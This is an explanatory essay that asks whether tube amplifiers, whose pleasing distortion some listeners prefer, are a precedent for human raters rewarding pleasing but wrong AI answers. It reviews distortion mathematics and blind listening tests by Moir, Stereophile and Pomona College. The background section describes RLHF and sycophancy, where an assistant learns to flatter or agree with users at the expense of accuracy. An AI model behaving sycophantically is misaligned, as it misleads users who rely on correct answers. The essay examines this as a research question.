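# Do Raters Reward Pleasing Errors? Blind Tests of Tube Amplifiers and Human Ratings of AI Outputs

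## Background on amplifiers, blind tests and ratings of AI answers

A tube amplifier is an audio amplifier that uses vacuum tubes, the glass devices used for electronic amplification before transistors replaced them. Tube amplifiers usually distort the signal more than transistor amplifiers do, yet some listeners prefer them, and a popular explanation is that the distortion sounds pleasant. Some AI researchers similarly worry that people who rate AI assistants' answers reward the ones that please them, even when those answers are wrong. These ratings help train the assistants. If the explanation for tube amplifiers is true, it could serve as a precedent, because people have been able to choose between accurate amplifiers and pleasant-sounding ones for decades, and a fair number have paid extra for the pleasant-sounding ones. One literature search found no published work that draws this comparison,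 so it is an argument to examine rather than an established view.

In both amplifier comparisons and ratings of AI answers, a person chooses between two things. A listener hears a song through amplifier A, then through amplifier B, and picks B. A rater reads two answers to a question about whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, and picks the second. Neither choice establishes whether the winner was accurate. The listener may have picked B because it was more faithful, because it was slightly louder, or because the listener saw its tubes glowing. The rater may have picked the second answer because it was correct, because it was friendlier, or because it was closer to what the rater already believed. Finding the reason for either choice requires a controlled test.

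### What an amplifier is for

A record player or phone puts out a small voltage that rises and falls in the pattern of the music. This signal is far too weak to move the cone of a loudspeaker, so an amplifier uses power from the mains to produce a larger copy of it. The ratio of output voltage to input voltage is called the gain. With a gain of 20, half a volt going in becomes ten volts coming out.

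In a vacuum tube, a heater warms a metal surface, the cathode, until it releases electrons. The electrons cross the vacuum to a second electrode, the anode, passing through a wire mesh called the grid. A small change in the grid's voltage causes a large change in the current reaching the anode, so a weak signal can control a strong one. A transistor does the same job inside a small piece of semiconductor, such as silicon, with no heater or vacuum, which is why transistor equipment is called "solid-state". It is smaller, cooler and more reliable than tube equipment.

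An amplifier's accuracy is how closely its output matches its input, apart from being larger. Peter Walker, whose company made the Quad amplifiers, called the ideal a "straight wire with gain", as quoted in Music Engineering's *Unchained Melody*. Real amplifiers fall short of this ideal in several ways.

Harmonic distortion adds tones at whole-number multiples of an input tone's frequency. If the input is the note A at 440 hertz (cycles per second), the output also contains faint tones at 880 and 1,320 hertz. Total harmonic distortion, or THD, is the combined size of these added tones relative to the original tone, usually given as a percentage. Intermodulation distortion occurs when two or more notes sound together, and adds tones at sums and differences of the input's frequencies. Notes at 440 and 550 hertz can produce extra tones at 110 and 990 hertz, which are not harmonics of either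 note.

An amplifier can also change the balance between bass and treble if it has a high output impedance, which is its internal resistance to delivering current. A loudspeaker sold as "8 ohms" may present 6 ohms to the amplifier at one frequency and 30 or more at another. When the amplifier's output impedance is high, those swings alter the tonal balance. Tube amplifiers usually have a much higher output impedance than transistor amplifiers. So a listener who really hears a difference and likes the tube amplifier may like the change in tonal balance and not the harmonic distortion, a possibility that the popular explanation leaves out.

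Accuracy hardly applies to guitar amplifiers, which are a large class of tube amplifiers. *Music Engineering* separates amplifiers for making music from amplifiers for reproducing it, and attributes many pointless arguments to people confusing the two. Guitar amplifiers belong to the first group. The early rock players of the 1950s and 1960s used simple tube amplifiers that distorted heavily, and that distortion became part of how an electric guitar is expected to sound. *The Cool Sound of Tubes* (IEEE Spectrum, 1998) gives one estimate that guitar amplifiers used as many as three out of every four audio tubes made in the world. Because a guitar amplifier is part of the instrument, it has no earlier original to match, so its popularity isn't evidence that people like inaccurate reproduction. A precedent for AI ratings has to come from the smaller market of home listening, where the equipment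 is supposed to reproduce a recording without changing it.

Similarly, accuracy matters for some AI answers and not others. It is irrelevant to a limerick about a cat but matters most in an answer about drug doses, where it means the extent to which the answer's claims are true.

### How tube sound became a selling point

Nobody talked about tube sound until there were transistor amplifiers to compare it with. J. Gordon Holt, the founder of the American audio magazine Stereophile, recalled in the magazine's *Those Durable Bottles* that a small transistor preamplifier amazed him in about 1958, and that he and other audio enthusiasts confidently predicted the tube would be gone within ten years. Twenty-five years later he was reporting a tube renaissance. He wrote that tubes were inconvenient, unreliable and expensive, and that their only advantage was their sound. People who liked that sound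 called it "musical", while those who didn't called it "euphonically colored". Holt thought it was a little of both.

New makers of tube equipment, such as Audio Research and Conrad-Johnson, appeared during the 1970s. The field stayed small until the late 1980s, when, according to IEEE Spectrum, interest and the number of manufacturers began to climb steeply. By one rough estimate, demand for tubes in guitar amplifiers and high-end audio grew by 10 percent a year from then on, including during the American recession of 1991–92. Reviewers contributed a lot to the high-end growth. A good review in an influential magazine could sell hundreds or even thousands of units and establish an unknown firm, while a bad review could ruin one. In the early 1990s, according to Stereophile's *Tube Amplification Moves West*, Peter Qvortrup of the British firm Audio Note was marketing tube amplifiers in the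 United States as luxury goods.

Eric Barbour, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum history, worked for a tube manufacturer, which is a reason to read the history's technical case for tubes with some care. But he is frank about the marketing and describes the reviewers' listening tests as rarely rigorous.

The sales show that many people wanted tube amplifiers. They are consistent with the idea that buyers liked pleasing distortion, but they fit several other explanations equally well. The buyers knew what they were buying, had often read the review, and could see the tubes. Not all of them thought they were choosing a pleasant error. Barbour reports that audiophiles often preferred tubes for a clean sound, in some cases more detailed and lifelike than that of most early solid-state equipment. Some transistor designs did have crossover distortion, an audible fault that published specifications often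 failed to reveal, so a listener in 1970 who picked a tube amplifier over one of those may have been picking the more accurate device. Holt himself suspected that accuracy lay somewhere between the two sounds.

### Blinding and level matching

Unlike a buyer, the judge in a blind test compares the items without knowing which is which. In a double-blind test, the people in contact with the judge do not know either, so they cannot give the answer away by a glance or tone of voice.

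The test equipment can also reveal which amplifier is playing. David Clark, who co-founded a company that built switch boxes for blind tests, found an example in the late 1970s. The relay in his box left an audible gap when it changed from one amplifier to the other. If the mystery device was the same amplifier the listener had just been hearing, there was no gap, so anybody who noticed this could score perfectly without hearing any difference in the music. Clark fixed the problem by inserting the same 50-millisecond pause at every switch.

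Level matching means setting two devices to equal loudness before comparing them. Listeners tend to think a device sounds better when it plays very slightly louder, and mismatches as small as 0.1 or 0.15 decibels, a voltage difference of between 1 and 2 percent, have been enough to produce this effect. Without level matching, listeners in a blind test of two amplifiers may prefer one only because it is louder.

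Some audio critics reject blind tests altogether. They argue that quick switching under test conditions disturbs normal listening, and that discerning listeners need days or weeks in relaxed surroundings. This might be a reason to think blind tests miss real differences, but it is no reason to trust sighted comparisons, in which listeners report differences that do not exist.

### Detection, preference and fidelity

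Researchers ask listeners three different questions, and people who argue about amplifiers often treat the answer to one as the answer to another.

A detection test establishes only whether two items differ audibly. In the simplest version, the listener hears two excerpts and answers "same" or "different". Some of the pairs must be identical to reveal response bias, a judge's tendency to give one answer more often regardless of what is presented. A listener who always answers "different" will be right on every pair that differs, so the habit shows only on the identical pairs. The ABX test is another detection test. The listener hears A, then B, then X, which is one of the two chosen at random, and has to identify X. W. A. Munson and Mark Gardner of Bell Labs described the original procedure in 1950.

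Guessing gives the right answer half the time in an ABX test, so testers run many trials. With 16 trials, the usual pass mark is 12 correct, which a pure guesser reaches a little less than 4 percent of the time. A single failure is weak evidence that a listener can't hear a difference, because even a listener who is right on 70 percent of trials in the long run will score below 12 more than half the time. A long run of failures by many listeners is stronger evidence, as is a failure by listeners who have shown in the same test that they can hear small faults.

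A preference test establishes which item the judge likes better. In an amplifier test, the listener hears two amplifiers and answers "A", "B" or "no preference". An even split between A and B can mean that nobody heard a difference, or that everybody did and half preferred each amplifier. Repeating the comparison shows which is true, because a listener with a real preference will keep choosing the same amplifier and a guesser will not.

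A test that shows listeners can hear a difference between two amplifiers doesn't show whether they like it. A listener can identify X correctly in sixteen trials out of sixteen and love the difference, hate it or not care. So even where people can tell tubes from transistors, that is little evidence that they like what tubes do. But if listeners consistently prefer one amplifier in a properly blind and level-matched test, they can hear a difference.

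A fidelity test measures how close an item is to a known original. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets standards for telecommunications and broadcasting, publishes two standard versions of this test. In the ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), an expert listener can switch freely among three signals. Signal A is the original. Signals B and C are a hidden copy of the original and the version under test, in random order. The listener grades B and C against A on a scale from 5.0 (any impairment is imperceptible) to 1.0 (very annoying). The hidden copy should get a 5.0, and a listener who cannot identify it is not hearing the difference.

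The ITU counts any perceived difference from the original as an impairment, even a pleasing one such as added warmth. An audible but inoffensive change is graded 4.0, and the scale stops at 5.0, so listeners can penalize a pleasing change less than an unpleasant one but can't grade it above the original.

ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) describes the second version, MUSHRA, which is for larger faults. Skilled listeners first adjust the loudness of the excerpts. Each test listener then scores a batch of versions from 0 to 100, with the original available for comparison. The batch includes a hidden copy of the original and two hidden "anchors", deliberately muffled copies that keep the scale steady. If a listener gives the hidden original less than 90 on more than 15 percent of the excerpts, the experimenters drop that listener's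 scores. This is a sensible check on carelessness, but it would also remove anybody who honestly preferred a coloured version and marked the original down for lacking the colour. Fidelity tests exclude taste by design, so they cannot show which version people prefer.

To show that listeners reward a pleasing error, researchers must show that listeners choose the less accurate device in a blind preference test. They can establish which device is less accurate with instruments or a fidelity test.

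### How ratings train an assistant

Ratings of AI answers are mostly preference tests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts with a language model that can already write passable answers, normally because its developers have trained it on examples of good ones.

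1. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a paid worker marks the one he or she prefers. Workers do this many thousands of times.
2. The developers train a second model on those choices. Given a prompt and an answer, it outputs a score, and training adjusts it until the answers that people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. This is the reward model, which Sharma and colleagues call a preference model.
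3. The assistant then writes answers to a fresh supply of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

People don't read most of the answers in the third step. The reward model judges them in place of the raters, and it only roughly matches the raters' choices. One large reward model, trained on a well-known set of human comparisons, agreed with the human choice about 72 percent of the time. Developers have also replaced some of the human choices in the first step with another AI's choices.

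Ratings of AI answers lack some of the controls used in a careful listening test. The batch usually has no hidden original, meaning an answer already known to be correct, so a rater who marks down a correct answer goes unnoticed. There is also little that resembles level matching. Two amplifiers can be set to equal loudness, but two answers may differ in length, tone, confidence and correctness all at once, and the rater gives a single verdict on the whole answer. The rater may not know the right answer either. An engineer can compare an amplifier's input and output on a screen, whereas checking an AI answer requires someone to find out what is correct.

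What people fear most from this arrangement is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. An assistant can become sycophantic without intending to flatter. If raters prefer flattering answers, the reward model will score those answers highly, and training will produce more of them.

### The four links

For tube amplifiers to be a precedent for all this, four things have to be true.

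1. The distortion is audible. Listeners can tell, blind and at matched levels, that it is there.
2. Listeners like it when they are blind and all else is equal. Equal loudness is part of that, and so is equal tonal balance, because otherwise output impedance may be doing the work.
3. Raters of AI answers behave similarly, choosing the pleasing answer over the accurate one when the two come apart.
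4. Training passes the raters' taste on to the model, so that the assistant ends up making more of the errors they liked.

The second is the weakest part of the audio story, since the published blind tests give it little support. The third is complicated because, in the data that Sharma and colleagues examined, raters favoured both answers that matched the user's views and truthful ones. The fourth has no direct counterpart in audio, because an amplifier does not change when somebody enjoys it. The closest equivalent is the market, where makers build more of what sells, but buyers can see the tubes, unlike listeners in a blind test.

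If either of the first two links in the argument fails, tube amplifiers are no longer a precedent for the worry about AI ratings, but that worry still rests on the evidence about raters and training. If both links hold, they would make it more believable that people choose pleasing errors without knowing it. Somebody would still have to test whether raters do so when judging a paragraph about medicine.

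## What a tube amplifier does to the signal

Tube amplifiers change a signal in three main ways. Their response is slightly curved, which adds new tones to the music. They tend to round off peaks that are too large for them, where transistor amplifiers cut the peaks flat. And their high output impedance lets the loudspeaker alter the balance between bass and treble. People who credit distortion for the appeal of tube amplifiers usually mean the new tones, and often say they are pleasant because they harmonize with the music. Trigonometry shows that the tones harmonize with a single note but mostly don't with a chord.

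### Curvature

For an accurate amplifier, a graph of output against input is a straight line. A real amplifier's graph bends a little, and engineers describe the bend with a series of powers of the input, as Pearce does in *GSW… Non-Linear Effects* (2007), a set of university lecture notes. The simplest version stops at the square:

y = x + a·x²

Here x is the input, y is the output divided by the ordinary gain, and a measures how strong the bend is.

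Suppose the input is one pure tone, x = cos(ωt), as large as the amplifier is meant to handle. Since cos²(ωt) equals ½ + ½cos(2ωt), the output is:

y = cos(ωt) + (a/2)·cos(2ωt) + a/2

The last term is a constant voltage, which a capacitor or transformer blocks from reaching the loudspeaker. The middle term is a new tone at twice the original frequency, called the second harmonic. If a is 0.02, the second harmonic is 1 percent as large as the original tone, so the THD is 1 percent. Halving the input level halves the original tone but cuts the harmonic to a quarter, so the THD falls to 0.5 percent. Quiet music therefore has proportionally less of this kind of distortion than loud music.

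The equation is a fair description of a triode, the basic three-electrode tube. *The thermionic valve and its uses for low powered guitar amplification* (Aitchison, 2011) gives the textbook law, in which the current is proportional to the voltage raised to the power of three-halves. Expanding that law produces a sizeable x² term and much smaller higher-order terms. If the second harmonic is 1 percent of the fundamental, the third is about 0.007 percent. Real triodes deviate from the law, but the second harmonic usually still dominates.

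The second harmonic is an octave above the original note, the most consonant interval between two different notes. The third is an octave and a fifth above, which is also consonant. The argument that tube distortion is musical is based on these intervals. In 1977 the audio writer Jean Hiraga went further and claimed that certain patterns of harmonics make an amplifier sound more natural. But the distortion is this simple only for a single pure tone, and very little music consists of one.

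### What happens to a chord

Now suppose the input is two notes of equal size from an A major chord, an A at 440 hertz and a C sharp at 554. Squaring their sum gives the square of each note, as before, and a cross term, 2·cos(p)·cos(q). The cross term equals cos(p + q) + cos(p − q), which is one tone at the sum of the two frequencies and one at the difference.

The amplifier therefore adds four tones. Two are the expected octaves, at 880 and 1,108 hertz. The other two are intermodulation tones, at 994 hertz, slightly sharp of a B, and at 114 hertz, between an A and a B flat. Neither intermodulation tone belongs to the chord, and both are larger than the harmonics. When a is 0.02 and each note is at half of full scale, each harmonic is 0.5 percent of the size of a note, and each intermodulation tone is 1 percent.

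The imbalance grows as the music gets denser. Take N tones of equal size, with frequencies unrelated to each other so that no two of the added tones coincide. Each tone produces one harmonic, which makes N harmonics. Each pair of tones produces two intermodulation tones, and there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which makes N(N − 1) intermodulation tones. Each of those has twice the amplitude of a harmonic and so four times the power. Dividing one total by the other gives:

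intermodulation power ÷ harmonic power = 4(N − 1)

The ratio of intermodulation power to harmonic power is 4 for two tones, 36 for ten and 116 for thirty. This agrees with *Non-Linear Distortion in Transmission Systems* (1945), in which Brockbank and Wass, two British Post Office researchers, studied how to send many signals through one shared amplifier. Keith Howard reports in Stereophile that with thirty or more tones, they found less than 1 percent as much power in the harmonics as in the intermodulation.

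A total harmonic distortion (THD) figure is a poor guide to how much an amplifier distorts dense music. If thirty tones share the full range of an amplifier with 1 percent THD, all the harmonics together come to about 0.03 percent of the signal and the intermodulation comes to about 0.36 percent. Howard finds it hard to believe that the consonance of the harmonics could matter much under those conditions. Rod Elliott, who designs audio circuits, says more bluntly in *Valves vs. Transistors (Part I)* (2009) that no distortion is nice, because even second harmonic distortion brings intermodulation with it. He admits to a bias in favour of transistors, but the algebra supports his point about intermodulation.

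A solo instrument is an exception. A violin playing an A already produces tones at 440, 880, 1,320 hertz and so on, and the sums and differences of those frequencies are also multiples of 440. The American audio company Altec (1946) pointed out that distorting such a sound only changes the relative strengths of harmonics it already has, and that small changes of this kind are hard to hear. So the consonance argument, if it holds at all, should hold for an unaccompanied flute but not for an orchestra.

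The calculation removes the usual reason for expecting the distortion to be pleasant, but it does not show what people like. Equal, unrelated tones are a convenient assumption, and power is a poor guide to audibility because the ear often misses a faint tone close to a loud one.

### Single-ended circuits, push-pull circuits and feedback

Whether a tube amplifier produces much second harmonic at all depends on its circuit. In a single-ended output stage, one tube (or several working in parallel) handles the whole waveform, and the equation above applies. A push-pull stage uses two tubes. One receives the signal, the other receives an upside-down copy, and the output transformer subtracts one result from the other. With a cubic term included, the sum goes like this:

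(x + a·x² + b·x³) − (−x + a·x² − b·x³) = 2x + 2b·x³

The square terms have cancelled, so the second harmonic and the tones at 994 and 114 hertz are gone. The cubic term remains and produces a third harmonic and other intermodulation tones, for example at 326 and 1,434 hertz for the same A and C sharp.

Real tubes never match perfectly, so the cancellation is incomplete. J. Gordon Holt wrote in Stereophile in 1971 that push-pull operation removes most of the second harmonic and leaves the third as the strongest. According to Elliott, every respectable manufacturer had dropped the single-ended triode output stage by the 1940s, though it has since come back as a luxury. People who attribute a push-pull tube amplifier's warmth to the second harmonic may be wrong, because the output stage removes most of it.

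Feedback subtracts a fraction of the amplifier's output from its input, so any error in the output produces a correction, but the gain falls. Using feedback to reduce the gain from 200 to 20 also cuts the distortion and the output impedance by a factor of roughly ten.

Tube amplifiers usually can't use as much feedback as transistor amplifiers, because most tube designs need a transformer between the tubes and the loudspeaker, and the transformer shifts the timing of very low and very high frequencies. Past a certain amount of feedback, the corrections arrive so late that they reinforce the errors and the amplifier oscillates. Manufacturers who paid for very good transformers could use more feedback. Elliott says that some of the best tube amplifiers have distortion below 0.1 percent, and that careful designs got their output impedance under half an ohm. Single-ended amplifiers with no feedback,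 at the other extreme, can produce several percent of distortion at full power. A finding about one of these kinds of tube amplifier may not hold for the other.

### Overload

An amplifier clips the peaks of a signal when they would exceed its maximum output voltage. Hard clipping cuts the peaks off flat, leaving sharp corners in the waveform, while soft clipping rounds the peaks. Sharp corners add strong high harmonics, such as the seventh and ninth, which sound worse than low ones. Around 1950 the BBC engineer D. E. L. Shorter found that distortion measurements matched listeners' opinions better when he multiplied each harmonic by n²/4, where n is the harmonic's number. This gives the seventh harmonic about twelve times the weight of the second.

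Tubes clip softly for two reasons, which Aitchison takes from earlier work on guitar amplifiers. On large positive swings, the grid starts to attract electrons. The resulting current loads the circuit feeding the grid, which gradually flattens the peak. On large negative swings, the current through the tube falls gradually towards zero. A transistor reaches both limits more suddenly.

But feedback probably affects how sharply an amplifier clips at least as much as the choice of tube or transistor does. Eric Barbour, whom Aitchison quotes, thought that tubes by themselves clip only slightly more softly than transistors, and that the heavy feedback in most solid-state designs squares off the peaks. Feedback keeps the output accurate while the amplifier has gain to spare. Once the output reaches its limit, feedback can no longer correct it, and the waveform goes from nearly perfect to flat almost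 at once.

At home, all this matters only if the amplifier runs out of power. Music that averages 1 watt, with peaks 10 decibels higher, needs 10 watts for the peaks, so an 8-watt single-ended tube amplifier will clip them but a 50-watt amplifier won't.

### Hamm's microphone preamplifiers

*Tubes Versus Transistors* (Hamm, 1973), the best-known paper on tube sound, is about overload in recording studios, where a preamplifier first boosts the weak signal from a microphone. Hamm measured how strong those signals were. A microphone a foot from a large drum put out so much voltage that a typical preamplifier, at its usual gain, would have had to deliver almost 20 decibels more than it could, or nearly ten times its maximum voltage. Studios with transistor consoles had to weaken the signal before amplifying it, but most tube consoles had no provision for this and seemed to manage without it.

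Russell Hamm, a recording engineer, then set up three preamplifiers with the same gain and the same overload point. One used transistors, one used tubes, and the third was an operational amplifier, a packaged circuit with very high gain. An informal group of studio staff listened to the drum through each, and all agreed that the transistor preamplifier and the operational amplifier sounded severely distorted while the tube preamplifier sounded clean. When Hamm reduced the signal to the normal range, all three sounded very clean. When he pushed them far into overload, they sounded equally bad.

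Hamm also measured about fifty circuits. In single stages, total distortion rose at about the same rate for tubes and transistors, and he called the belief that tubes overload more gently "obviously a myth". He found that the circuits differed in which harmonics they produced. Overloaded triode preamplifiers produced mostly second and third harmonics, transistor preamplifiers a strong third, and operational amplifiers only odd harmonics, with the fifth and seventh rising steeply. He concluded that operational amplifiers became objectionable within about 5 decibels of overload and transistors within about 10, while tubes could go to 20 or more.

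This is weaker support for the popular explanation than its fame suggests. Hamm's listeners said that the tube preamplifier sounded clean, which suggests that they didn't notice its distortion. They didn't say that they enjoyed it. His paper also contains a rival explanation, which is loudness. Hamm found that the tube preamplifier's output rose by only 2 to 4 decibels over the first 15 to 20 decibels of overload, much as if an engineer were holding down the peaks. That let engineers record everything else at a higher level. He wrote that tubes "sound louder", and sounding louder can be enough to win a comparison.

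Elliott calls Hamm's listening results "worse than useless" because Hamm mentions no double-blind testing. That complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the measurements of harmonics. Others have disputed the finding that the preamplifiers sounded alike when not overloaded. Holt insisted in Stereophile that the tube sound is audible at all levels. Stroe's *Valve vs. solid-state microphone preamplifier* found perceivable differences in an ABX comparison of two microphone preamplifiers running at low voltages, even in the range where both were meant to be linear.

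In a published reply to Hamm, the mastering engineer R. Steven Mintz argued that the sound depends on the circuit, and that a designer can obtain or avoid a particular sound with either tubes or transistors. Hamm's choice of circuits gives this argument some support, because the two tube preamplifiers he presented as typical were single-ended, while the transistor ones had push-pull outputs, which suppress even harmonics whether they use tubes or transistors. However, he reported that the push-pull triode circuits he tested behaved like the single-ended ones.

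Dwight Monteith and Richard Flowers tried to prove Mintz's point by building a preamplifier, which they described in *Transistors Can Sound Better Than Tubes* (1977). It used high-voltage transistors to handle signals as large as a tube circuit could. When severely overloaded, it produced harmonics that they called comparable to those of tube preamplifiers and "perhaps more pleasing". Hamm replied that they had offered no evidence from listeners.

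More than thirty years later, Aitchison rebuilt the transistor circuit and compared it with a common triode preamplifier. He recorded an electric guitar through both at matching distortion levels of up to 16 percent, then equalized the loudness. Nine listeners gave usable scores, and they preferred the triode's distortion throughout. Aitchison excluded a tenth, who scored everything highly and said all the distortion sounded good. The second harmonic was dominant in both circuits, so that alone can't explain the preference. Aitchison suspected that the higher harmonics were responsible, because they rose more abruptly in the transistor circuit.

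The study was a small pilot that ranked two heavily distorted guitars. Its result still counts against the claim in Monteith and Flowers's title, but not against Mintz's argument, since another transistor circuit might have done better.

### Output impedance

The remaining change involves no new tones at all. An amplifier's output impedance, R, and the loudspeaker's impedance, Z, share the available voltage between them. The loudspeaker's share is:

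gain = Z/(Z + R)

Suppose that Z ranges from 4 ohms at some frequencies to 30 at others, and that a tube amplifier has an output impedance of 2 ohms. The loudspeaker receives 4/6 of the voltage, or 67 percent, where its impedance is lowest and 30/32, or 94 percent, where it is highest. That is a difference of about 3 decibels. With a transistor amplifier at 0.05 ohms, the two shares are 98.8 and 99.8 percent, and the difference is about 0.1 decibels. (The formula treats the loudspeaker as a plain resistance. A real one also shifts the timing of the current, which alters the exact figures.)

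This makes the amplifier inaccurate, but it isn't harmonic distortion, because doubling the input still doubles the output and no new frequencies appear. It acts like a tone control that the listener didn't set and can't adjust. A 2-ohm resistor wired between a transistor amplifier and its loudspeaker would have much the same effect and cost very little.

A tube amplifier's effect on the signal also depends on the loudspeaker. A loudspeaker's impedance usually peaks in the bass, at the woofer's resonant frequency, so a tube amplifier tends to boost the bass there. It also has less control over the woofer, which may keep moving after a note ends. An early Stereophile review reported tighter, cleaner bass from transistor amplifiers and attributed it to this difference in control, not to any special sound of transistors.

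Elliott has compared high and low output impedance for many people, and says that almost everyone thinks the high one sounds better at first. He says they notice only after a while that the midrange is subdued or that parts of it are missing. He doesn't report blinding the listeners or matching the levels, so they could have preferred the high impedance just because the extra bass made the music louder. Still, Elliott isn't fond of tubes, which makes a bias in their favor less likely. If he is right, people enjoy this inaccuracy, at least at first.

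In a 1981 test of guitar amplifiers, which Aitchison describes, W. Bussey and R. Haigler removed the tonal difference by matching the gain and frequency response of a tube amplifier and a transistor amplifier. Twelve experienced guitarists switched between the two with a foot pedal. Below clipping, eleven couldn't reliably tell them apart, and the twelfth was right in two trials out of three, a score that someone guessing would equal or beat half the time. When the amplifiers were clipping, half of the guitarists could hear a difference.

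## What blind comparisons of tube and solid-state amplifiers found

Since the 1970s, engineers and audio magazines have compared tube and transistor amplifiers in blind tests, playing music through home loudspeakers. Most tests measured only whether listeners could hear a difference. James Moir, a British consulting engineer, asked his listeners which amplifier they preferred, so his test is the most relevant to the claim that people like what tubes do to music.

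### Moir's preference test

Moir (1978), in *Valves versus transistors*, compared three amplifiers made by Quad, which commissioned the test. ("Valve" is British for "tube.") The Quad II was a tube design, the 303 was Quad's first transistor amplifier, and the 405 was its then-current transistor model. Moir set all three to the same output voltage, fed them from studio tapes, and watched an oscilloscope to make sure none overloaded.

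Six experienced listeners sat in a furnished lounge while the operators worked in the next room. The listeners heard a 30-second excerpt through amplifier A and then, after a second or two, the same excerpt through amplifier B. Each wrote "I prefer A", "I prefer B" or "I have no preference". Over one day, each listener judged every pair of amplifiers 24 times, for a total of 144 judgements per pair. In another 144 judgements, A and B were the same amplifier, and the listeners had no way of knowing this.

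| Amplifiers compared | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quad II (tube) and 405 | 24 | 31 | 89 |
| Quad II (tube) and 303 | 25 | 28 | 91 |
| 303 and 405 | 30 | 19 | 95 |
| Same amplifier twice | 46 for either | | 98 |

In total, the tube amplifier received 49 votes and the transistor amplifiers received 59. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven nearly 40 percent of the time. Most of the votes were probably guesses, because listeners stated a preference almost as often when they heard one amplifier twice (32 percent) as when they heard two different ones (36 percent). One listener preferred A or B in 14 of the 24 trials in which A and B were the same amplifier.

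Moir published each listener's votes, and nobody showed a consistent preference, so the totals weren't even because opposite preferences cancelled out. The listener with the most uneven votes chose a transistor amplifier 13 times and the tube amplifier 6 times. About one in six people tossing a coin 19 times would get a split at least that uneven. A trial run a few days earlier, with different listeners and music, also showed no preference.

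Quad was selling transistor amplifiers by then, so it had an interest in this result, and Moir, who called tube enthusiasts a "cult", was hardly neutral. He invited some of them onto the panel and used the loudspeakers that one of them had insisted on. They accepted the invitation but then withdrew, so the people most likely to prefer the tube amplifier didn't take part.

The choice of tube amplifier is a bigger limitation. Moir estimated that the best amplifiers had less than a hundredth of the distortion of the recordings and loudspeakers, which he thought had probably masked any distortion from his three amplifiers. The Quad II therefore added very little distortion for listeners to prefer. Moir's result is good evidence against the idea that people prefer tubes as such, but weak evidence about how they would judge a single-ended amplifier with several percent distortion. He also kept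 all three amplifiers below overload, and suspected that overload was one reason some reviewers had reported large differences.

### Five hundred listeners at a hi-fi show

In April 1989 John Atkinson, the editor of Stereophile, ran a much larger test at the magazine's show in San Mateo, California. He compared a $750 Adcom solid-state amplifier with a $4,900 pair of VTL tube monoblocks (amplifiers with one channel each). He matched their output at 1,000 hertz to within a small fraction of a percent.

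In this detection test, the audience at each of eight sessions heard seven pieces of music twice each, for about 90 seconds a time, and marked "same" or "different" on a score sheet. An operator behind a curtain unplugged and replugged the loudspeaker leads between hearings even when he wasn't changing the amplifier, so the noise and delay didn't reveal whether it had changed. According to Stereophile, 505 listeners gave 3,530 answers, of which 1,846 (52.3 percent) were correct. Atkinson calculated that guessing would produce such a high score only about once in a thousand tries, and concluded that there was probably a small but real audible difference.

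In Stereophile's *Listening tests & discerning listeners*, several readers soon pointed out a problem with the test. The audience had a strong response bias. It answered "different" in 64 percent of the trials in which the amplifiers differed, but also in 62 percent of the trials in which the same amplifier played twice. The test also happened to include more different pairs than identical ones, 30 against 26, so anyone who wrote "different" every time would have scored 53.6 percent on average, better than the audience did.

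Herman Burstein, a professor who reanalysed the data in Stereophile's *Listening tests*, worked out what guessers with the audience's bias would score:

chance score = (share of different pairs × share of "different" answers) + (share of identical pairs × share of "same" answers)

chance score = 0.536 × 0.631 + 0.464 × 0.369 = 0.509

So the audience had beaten chance by about 1.4 percentage points, not 2.3 as Atkinson had thought. Burstein estimated that guessing would produce a score this high 5.5 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance.

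Experimenters who later repeated the test at Pomona College raised another objection in Stereophile's *An Amplifier Listening Test*. One person's seven answers all reflect the same habits and hearing, they argued, so they shouldn't count as seven independent results. When the experimenters counted people instead of answers, they found that guessing would produce scores at least this unusual 75 percent of the time. Atkinson replied in Stereophile's *A Comment on the Statistics* that no trial had any causal effect on the next, so each should count separately. The experimenters' calculation also tests the whole spread of scores at once, so it can easily miss a small shift in the average. Whichever method is right, any effect was tiny.

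A few listeners may have been able to hear the difference. Six people got all seven answers right, and 37 got six right. Guessing alone would produce about four perfect scores and 28 scores of six. Burstein estimated that 5.5 percent of the audience could hear the difference, with a range of uncertainty from 0.5 to 11 percent.

Listeners who did hear a difference may have been hearing a change in tonal balance. Atkinson, in *John Atkinson scratches his head*, reported that the VTL's output at the loudspeaker terminals was as much as 1.5 decibels below the Adcom's at 80, 500 and 16,000 hertz, because the VTL's output impedance interacted with the loudspeaker's impedance. He accepted that this could explain why people could tell the amplifiers apart, and proposed that the next test use two amplifiers with the same output impedance.

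Atkinson had "no doubt" that the VTL was more pleasant to listen to for long periods. He had formed this opinion over days of listening in which he knew which amplifier was playing, what it cost, and how highly J. Gordon Holt had rated it. Stereophile reported that after the sessions, when listeners learned the prices of the two amplifiers they had just failed to tell apart, many said the VTL wouldn't be worth the extra money to them.

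### The Pomona College repeat

The Pomona experimenters suspected that the crowded hotel room had hidden a real difference. It held more than 50 people, so few could sit in a good position between the loudspeakers, and their bodies and tweed jackets would have absorbed much of the treble. The experimenters bought the same two models of amplifier and set them up in a carpeted classroom with a pair of MartinLogan electrostatic loudspeakers. They reported in Stereophile that they tested eight people there, one or two at a time. Three were long-standing enthusiasts with expensive systems, and the other five worked in the building that summer.

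Each person judged four pairs that differed and four that were identical, so someone who always answered "different" would have scored half. The experimenters also used each piece of music in an identical pair for some listeners and in a differing pair for others, so that a piece that inclined people to say "same" would not raise or lower the total.

Stereophile published the scores, which were much higher than at the show. One person got all eight right, four got seven, one got six, one got four and one got two. Together they got 48 out of 64 right, or 75 percent. Someone guessing would get seven or more out of eight less than 4 percent of the time, but five of these eight people did.

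This is the best evidence that people can tell a tube amplifier from a transistor amplifier in a blind test. The sample was small, but luck is unlikely to explain such high scores, and response bias can't explain them.

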